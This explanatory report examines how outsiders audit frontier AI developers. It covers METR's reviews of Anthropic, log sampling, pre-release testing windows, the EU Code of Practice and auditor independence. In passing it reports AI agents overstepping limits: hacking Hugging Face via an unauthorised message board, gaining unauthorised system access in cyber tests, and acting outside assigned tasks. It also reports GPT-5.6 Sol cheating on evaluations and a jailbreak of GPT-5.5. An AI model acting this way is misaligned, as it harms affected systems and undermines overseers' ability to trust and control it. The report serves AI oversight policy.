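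The clearest error appeared in an unredacted passage. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with those five. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the survey questions and on summaries of the follow-ups. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

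In the original version of its review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it could not read the conversations.

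METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different access for each. For the section on misaligned models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had given its own model Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code to review the report. The model could therefore consult more of the underlying record than that section's outside reviewers could.

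METR had the private version of the section on automated research, along with extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

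Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems. A reviewer who can search a company's systems no longer depends on staff to identify relevant files. However, under its own policy, Anthropic shows staff with regular clearance a Risk Report with some redactions and keeps the full text for a smaller group, so an outsider needs to know which level of employee access they have.

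### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders work on its premises in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, coordinating the attack through an unauthorised message board. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there, according to a summary reposted by beSpacific (2026). They focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's internal investigation.

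The reviewers stated these limits at the start and said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance covers what they learned but could not publish, but not material from before 7 July that they never examined, which might have shown whether the agents had done something similar earlier. A narrow scope can therefore hide more than a redaction, even when a reviewer describes both honestly.

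### Logs and who selects them

A log of an AI agent typically records the prompt, the reasoning the model wrote, each command it ran through a software tool, and the result. Logs of internal deployment can also record which employee or program started the agent and what permissions it had. The logs are large. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

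Even a complete log needs interpretation. In its first account of the incidents, in July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It later withdrew that strong claim, after comparing the reasoning with the evidence the models had seen and re-running parts of the logs with that evidence changed. An overseer who had received only extracts from the reasoning would have had little reason to question the first account. Anthropic has since published the full transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can compare the reasoning with the evidence themselves.

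When a developer chooses the extracts, a reviewer who finds no faults in them learns almost nothing about the rest. Suppose a company holds 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which show a serious fault, and a reviewer reads 200. If the reviewer draws them at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the developer picks the 200, it can easily avoid all the faulty ones. An honest employee who picks "typical" examples may also leave them out, because faulty transcripts are unusual.

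Random sampling works poorly for very rare events, however. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six runs, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Finding such cases takes a search of the whole collection, and even that will miss any runs the collection leaves out.

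Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them only in August, while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which no sample of the original 141,000 transcripts could have revealed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

The office of Greg Casar, a US congressman, had raised the same problem in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. It complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of test its 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. These are the right questions to ask before reading any transcripts. A reviewer could also compare the developer's list with someone else's records. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved in the four incidents,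 so its records, if it kept any, might have exposed the gap sooner.

The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review. A reviewer could check this stage by sampling the roughly 472 million transcripts it excluded. If 3,000 random ones were all clean, the 3/*n* bound that applies to API tests would put the share of missed cases below 1 in 1,000. There could still be some 470,000 missed cases, so the check would catch a badly designed search but could not prove that the search had missed nothing.

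Under its agreement to investigate the incidents, METR can read transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, so it can look for cases that Anthropic did not identify instead of only reassessing the four it did. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it.

### Retention and privacy

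A search can't find records that a company has deleted. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened. If it had kept such transcripts for only 90 days, they would have been deleted by then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. By July its policy included a plan to gather and maintain central logs of all critical AI development. An overseer would benefit from asking for the retention schedule first, and from asking the developer to suspend deletion once a review begins.

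Customers' conversations are harder to keep and share than test transcripts because they can contain medical details or trade secrets, and because companies often promise business customers that they will delete the data quickly. A developer can remove names and account numbers before showing conversations to a reviewer, but that also removes evidence of whether, for example, fifty requests for help with a poison came from fifty students or from one person in a week, which affects how the reviewer should interpret them.

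The overseer can instead write a query for the developer to run and receive only counts or summaries. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Sharing only results protects customers better than handing over the conversations, but it gives the developer control of the evidence again, since the overseer has to trust that the developer ran the query on the complete data. Replacing each account number with a random code would be a useful compromise, because a reviewer could then see that the fifty requests came from one account without learning whose it was.

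### Researcher access programmes

Most academics never get access to a document room. Developers usually offer them free or cheaper API use instead. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a survey supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined the arrangements at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. It found that developers acted as gatekeepers who could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. None of the six shared information about usage trends, and leading developers kept their training data closed for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

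Definitions of a "researcher" can also exclude critics. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that EU copyright law limits the term to universities, research institutes and similar bodies whose main goal is research. This may exclude organisations that combine research with advocacy, as many groups studying AI's social effects do.

More recent programmes have worked the same way. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 in API credits to spend within a year, and Anthropic's has given credits for work on AI safety and alignment. Credits reduce the cost of running queries but don't give access to logs or internal documents. Participants must also still follow the developer's usage policies, which forbid much of what a safety researcher may need to try, such as getting round a model's safeguards.

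A developer's enforcement staff can't easily tell a researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions from someone who wants the instructions. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could suspend or close these researchers' accounts, and that few had an adequate appeals process. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced frames from films. The company loses nothing by imposing a ban, which can end a study overnight. The threat of a ban may also deter researchers from testing a developer whose models they need for other work.

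*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed legal and technical protections for good-faith research. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and would not suspend their accounts. Independent parties could approve researchers in advance or hear their appeals against suspension. Protection from suspension matters more in daily practice, since suspensions are far more common than lawsuits. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

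Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues would protect people according to their conduct, such as whether they reported the flaw to the company and avoided harming others, rather than their job title. This solves only part of the problem, because a developer can often judge good faith only after the test, when someone who would misuse a dangerous answer may already have it. Approval in advance reduces that risk but brings back a gatekeeper, so the proposal gives the job of approving to someone other than the developer.

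Harrington and Vermeulen concluded later in 2024 that the protections developers then offered might not be enough to stop legal risk from discouraging research. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every developer affected. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbours. Their version depends on auditors following established best practices, and they want it to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for harm caused by a careless test. Even a generous safe harbour would protect only research that people can already do through the interface, and would not give them access to the developer's files.

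### The CrowdTangle precedent

A company that owns the tool researchers use to study it can shut that tool down, as Meta did to social media researchers with CrowdTangle. Meta, then called Facebook, bought CrowdTangle in 2016. The tool tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists used it to publish rankings that embarrassed the company, including lists dominated by right-wing American commentators. Meta shut it down in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite an open letter from researchers and civil society groups asking it to wait.

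Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some ways, since it includes comments and view counts. But applicants must belong to an academic or non-profit research institution, which excludes most commercial newsrooms, and researchers must do much of their analysis in a controlled environment that limits what they can export. A university archive reviews the applications and decides who gets access, but Meta still decides what the library contains and what users may export. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for researchers were too burdensome and often left them with partial or unreliable data.

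Researchers who lost access to CrowdTangle could still read public Facebook posts by hand. An AI developer's internal logs have no public counterpart, so a researcher who loses access to them has nothing to compare the company's account with.

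## Pre-release testing by the developer's consent

Before a launch, when outside tests can still change the release, nobody outside the company can reach the model without the developer's consent.

### From agreement to release

The process begins with an agreement about what the evaluator may see and publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential material and not change its conclusions about safety. It reported that the review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

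The developer also chooses which version of the model to share. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a particular point in training) and the version without refusals, and let it read the raw chain of thought. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, that outside evaluators test different versions of a model, with or without its harmlessness training.

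The evaluators then test the model, often for only a few days, and send their results to the developer. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. Anthropic says outside results contribute to its launch decisions. However, the Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies have no obligation to listen to the evaluators they invite.

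The case behind that complaint also shows what happens when the final version arrives too late. In April 2026, after six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole category of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that configuration. AISI had also found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. This and its other findings about the model's abilities still applied at launch, because a new filter doesn't remove an ability. But its findings about the safeguards were out of date, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the new ones worked.

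Further training usually adds abilities, so if an early checkpoint can do something dangerous, the released model probably can too. A clean result on an early checkpoint is much weaker evidence about the released model, since the developer may add the missing ability afterwards. New checkpoints also use up testing time. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a launch on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, which was more useful to readers than a hurried assessment would have been.

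Even testing the final version of a model doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

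### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, according to Fortune (2025). That November, at the first international AI safety summit, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

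Within months, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI their models before deployment. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter summarizing the story. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Sunak and the companies never published detailed terms, so it is hard to tell whether the three companies broke a promise or never made the one he described. By 2026, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI several models before launch.

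At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, companies signed written commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report their models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly, and to explain whether and how outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. These promises concerned disclosure more than access, so a company that invited no outside testers could keep the second one by saying so.

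### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually describes its safety tests. It published a short one 22 days later. In a 17-page update on 28 April, Google mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them or say whether AISI was among them, according to TIME.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, said it had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London, and that other companies had apparently broken their promises too. For example, OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan,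 2025) reports that the letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. It told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the March release. In April, a senior Google director had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", a limited rollout to collect feedback before the full launch. She said Google had already run safety tests.

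The critics were right about disclosure. Google took five months to say that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, and "experimental" is a poor description of a product it had already offered to hundreds of millions of free users. Their case on testing was weaker, because the Seoul commitments did not clearly require companies to give AISI a model before release. Google's statement about the testing was accurate, but a reader could easily have thought the testing came before launch.

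### How long evaluators get

Few developers publish the exact dates the parliamentarians asked for. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the durations given in system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. The table uses those figures and adds GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Developer | Model and date | Evaluator | Published window |
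|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
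| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
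| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated |

The compiler of these figures used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the original documents. Other sources support two of the rows. METR wrote in its own report that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues also give less than a week for Sonnet 4.5. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

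The table is biased because many models had outside testers but no published testing duration. METR appears in more than half the rows largely because it tends to publish its dates. The direction of the bias is unclear, since developers have little reason to advertise a short window, while evaluators who felt rushed have good reason to mention one. The table therefore can't establish an industry average or prove that windows are shrinking, though the shortest window in it is AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6.

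METR's access to GPT-5 would just meet the EU Code's benchmark of 20 business days (four weeks) if the access lasted until launch, but it is unclear from the public record whether it did. METR actively tested the model for three weeks and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. A short window matters less to an evaluator with ready-made tests, such as SecureBio, which ran its own biology tests on two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

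### What the EU Code asks of its signatories

Developers that sign the Code commit to outside testing, which is otherwise voluntary. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the Code's drafters discussed removing the requirement for independent external evaluation but kept it in the final version.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model for each serious risk. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, use secure systems and agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them access that includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not undermine the tests by storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

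Much then depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what developers of such models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce risks. Developers' shared habits therefore help set the standard regulators will judge them by, which could favour short windows if everyone offers them. But habit alone would be a weak defence, because the Code itself sets the 20-day benchmark and a developer that relies on a particular best practice must be able to justify the choice to the AI Office. Charnock and colleagues' access levels are one attempt to make the standard more concrete.

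A signatory can do without an outside evaluator in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
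- The developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for similar models would cover many minor updates but should rarely cover a new flagship, since developers release flagships for their greater capability. The exemption for a failed search for a tester is easier to abuse, because few organisations can test for a risk such as biological weapons and a developer that offers unattractive terms may get no applicants.

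The AI Office can check both claims. The same text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to send the office a Model Report that justifies any decision to go without outside evaluators. If the signatory used them, the report must explain why it chose them and describe the access they received, unless the evaluators send that description themselves. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The office may therefore learn the durations missing from the table while outsiders do not.

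### Does consent give developers leverage?

An evaluator who needs a developer's invitation to test the next model has a reason not to offend that developer. The best-documented form of developers' power over evaluators is contractual. One example is OpenAI's right to block parts of METR's report, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

There is less evidence that developers punish critics. AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test, and AISI then received no access to Mythos 5.1. But eWeek also reported that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident, and the White House had reportedly asked to test new models first. This sequence is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it.

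Other cases count against the argument. OpenAI invited AISI back after the institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to a British government spokesperson quoted by Kelly, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists it as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had let a recent critic test its most sensitive product on the same subject. The results were again partly unfavourable. AISI found that in a minority of cases the model took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the limits were explicit, according to Futurum Group's analysis of the launch, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic, too, gave METR employee-level access after METR had criticised its risk reports several times.

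These examples can't rule out self-censorship. An evaluator may soften a sentence or skip an awkward test without any threat from the developer, and the published report wouldn't show it. The examples also involve the best-known evaluators. Journalists noticed when Anthropic left out AISI, but they probably wouldn't notice if a small university group stopped receiving invitations.

Developers also have reasons to want critics. Outsiders can find dangers that a company's own staff missed, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with enough time and information are less likely to exaggerate a danger. Favourable results carry more weight with customers and governments when they come from someone else. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported AISI's tests alongside its own when it described Claude Opus 5 as weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Developers also have a political motive.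 *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies amid attempts to prevent strict American and British rules. A developer with that aim needs testers whom politicians trust, which gives an institute such as AISI some leverage, but it does not need testers who can stop a launch.

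The EU Code gives evaluators some protection, mainly after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to models on the market and publish the criteria for choosing them. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Not inviting an evaluator to test the next model may not count as either kind of retaliation. If developers also had to publish their criteria for choosing pre-release testers, a rejected evaluator could at least ask which criterion it had failed to meet.

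## Who chooses, pays and restrains the auditor

An outside evaluator can have deep access but little independence, or the reverse. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI could block parts of its report. A university researcher who pays for the public API can publish an unflattering result without asking the developer, but has little evidence beyond the model's answers.

Deeper access can make an auditor less free to speak. An auditor who works only from public answers learns almost nothing the developer could call confidential, but one who spends a month inside the company's systems may find that the best evidence for a warning is a document they have promised not to quote. How much this matters depends on the contract.

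A developer can influence an auditor by choosing it, paying it, offering it more work, binding it to secrecy, editing its report or limiting what it examines. If a contract addresses only one or two of these, the developer can still use the others.

### Choosing and paying

Someone other than the audited company can commission the audit. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an assurance standard for subjects that don't fit a traditional financial audit, distinguishes the party responsible for the subject under examination, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who carries out the engagement. The commissioning party may be a regulator, the responsible company or a third party. In voluntary AI testing, the developer usually builds the model, runs many of the tests and commissions the outside reviewer.

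A developer that picks its own auditor can steer the result without asking anyone to be dishonest. Suppose five competent auditors use different methods, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. If the developer picks one at random, the chance that the audit misses the fault is 20%. If it can first learn how all five work and then hire one that will miss the fault, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, because only one of the five needs to miss it. A real developer could not predict the auditors' mistakes so well, and auditors who share methods would tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. But the developer often knows where its model is weak, so it can judge better than anyone else which methods would miss the problem.

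Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would stop a developer from rewarding the auditor that accepts the weakest contract, but the developer could still choose the auditor with the least suitable tests. Requiring developers to disclose which auditors they had approached and rejected would help with that.

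Payment by the audited company creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on those companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy has helped to fund assessments but is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, would bring the fund's founding members together and provide the initial money.

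Under such a fund, a company would no longer pay its auditor directly. But the industry would still be paying, and if the Forum also ran the fund, a harsh auditor could lose all its clients at once instead of one. The Forum's position is cautious. In a technical report, it describes how its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", to complement assessments by internal teams (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). A fund would protect auditors better if people outside the industry controlled the money and the appointments, and if developers could not reduce their contributions after a bad report.

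Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that runs much of its own work on a developer's models is operationally dependent, and has a reason to avoid conflict with that developer even if the developer never pays it.

### Future work

The hope of another contract can influence an auditor more than the current fee, which is already fixed. This influence is stronger when the auditor has few clients. An auditor paid equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income if one left, while a specialist with a single client would lose all of it. Few companies build the most advanced models, so even a successful auditor of them can't spread this risk across many clients.

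An audit firm may also hope to sell the developer something other than audits. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who runs an assessment firm, gives the example of an evaluator that helped to design the safety controls it later reviews. An unfavourable report would damage two of that evaluator's products. Large consultancies need particular care because the evaluation team may be independent while the rest of the firm is not. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, along with METR and SecureBio. To apply its own test of independence properly, Anthropic would have to look at all of Accenture's business with it, not only the evaluation contract.

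Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Without one, an auditor might go easy on a future employer, or a former employee might review decisions they had helped to make. But the people best able to judge an advanced model are often those who have recently built one. A long cooling-off period would keep some of them out of auditing altogether, even though Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow rapidly. Barring former employees only from reviewing their own old projects would exclude fewer people and still remove the most direct conflict.

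### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Some secrecy protects the public. The UK's AI Security Institute summarises a post by its Canadian counterpart, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which argues for maximum transparency. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but to withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats and insights into breaking a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help an attacker. Test questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability being tested.

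Developers also withhold commercial secrets, such as information about computing power and training. These secrets cause most of the difficulty because they can also be safety evidence. METR's first review of Anthropic depended partly on redacted estimates of computing power that METR could not verify. An auditor that can't publish such evidence can still tell readers that its conclusion relies on it, and whether the auditor checked it or took the company's word for it. A confidentiality agreement that forbids even this disclosure goes further than commercial secrecy requires.

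A developer also has a fair claim to read a report before publication, since auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. The developer could send its corrections in writing, the auditor could accept or reject each one, and both could keep the exchange for a later inspector. Letting the developer approve the report, rather than only comment on it, would give it much more power, because an auditor who expects a veto may censor the first draft.

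Auditors can write different versions of a report for different readers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summary or a redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. Sending the full text to a regulator would weaken the developer's control considerably, because the developer would gain less from softening the public version if an official could compare it with the full one.

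### Control of the scope

A developer can get a favourable report by giving its auditor a question that is unlikely to expose problems, even if it leaves the auditor free in every other respect. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, does its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system, even though nobody has lied to them.

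Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They would have auditors examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would set their own measures and criteria instead of validating ones the company had chosen, and could change the scope as problems emerged.

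No single audit could cover all of that in depth, and Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may concentrate on particular areas. An auditor with limited time needs a way to choose which areas to examine. According to the same AI Security Institute page, INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, recommends starting with decision-relevance. For an audit, that means asking which decision the result could change. If a developer proposes a scope under which no finding could delay a release or lead to a new safeguard, the auditor has good reason to ask for a different scope.

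An audit with a badly chosen scope may do harm as well as waste effort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly constructed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". A favourable report, even a narrow one, gives a company something to show customers, courts and politicians.

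### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested three reforms together in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat: random assignment of auditors, payment from a central source and re-checks of the auditors' work. Some of these reforms would transfer to AI better than others.

Central payment would transfer most easily. It requires a fund and an honest administrator, but no new science.

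Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors, but AI evaluators specialise. If a lottery sent a cybersecurity firm such as Irregular to assess a pathogen risk, the audit would be poor even though the auditor was independent. An administrator could instead draw lots within each specialism. But if only two organisations qualified in a specialism, each would audit the same developer about half the time and would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A lottery among several consortia, each with all the necessary expertise, would avoid mismatches but require many more qualified auditors.

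Re-checks are the hardest part to copy. Suppose that an auditor gains *G* in future business by softening a report. A second team re-checks a fraction *q* of all reports and exposes a softened one with probability *d*, and the auditor then suffers a penalty *P*. Softening the report doesn't pay if

*q* × *d* × *P* > *G*

If the second team re-checks one report in five and exposes nine in ten of the false reports it checks, the penalty has to be only about 5.6 times the gain from a false report. The penalty rises to 50 times the gain if the team exposes only one in ten. Few auditors could pay that much, and a regulator would hesitate to impose it on evidence that is rarely conclusive.

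With pollution, *d* can be high because a second team can measure the same pollutant at the same plant. Most serious AI risks have no agreed measurement of this kind. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. An auditor wanting to please a client could choose the method that produced the most reassuring number and defend the choice in good faith. A second team that preferred another method could not show that the first had lied. The problem may also grow, because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

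Some questions in an AI audit have definite answers. A second reviewer with Anthropic's files, for example, should agree with METR about whether a scan failed to run or a survey respondent gave a direct answer. Re-checks could therefore catch an auditor who invents evidence, ignores a document or never does the work. They would be much less likely to catch one who reads ambiguous evidence generously, and the final judgement that a risk is "low" usually depends on such evidence.

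It would also be harder to tell whether such a reform had worked. The Gujarat researchers could measure pollution as well as false reports, so they could check whether honest audits reduced it. Nobody can measure the catastrophes that an AI audit prevented. A regulator could instead count lesser failures, such as serious security holes found soon after an auditor approves a model's safeguards, but the count would depend partly on how hard others had looked for them.

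### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI generally.
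- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information. They rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
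- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The scale makes narrow audits easier to recognise. If a developer advertised an AAL-1 audit, informed customers would know that the auditor had not tested most of the company's claims. Even an audit that met the near-term goal, the second level, could not rule out a determined effort to deceive the auditor, as a fourth-level audit is meant to do.

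An audit's assurance level should not be used as a proxy for the auditor's independence, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a separate principle. An auditor could examine internal files in enough depth for AAL-2 while working for a company that could veto the report. A useful audit report would therefore state the assurance level alongside who chose the auditor, who paid and who could change the text.

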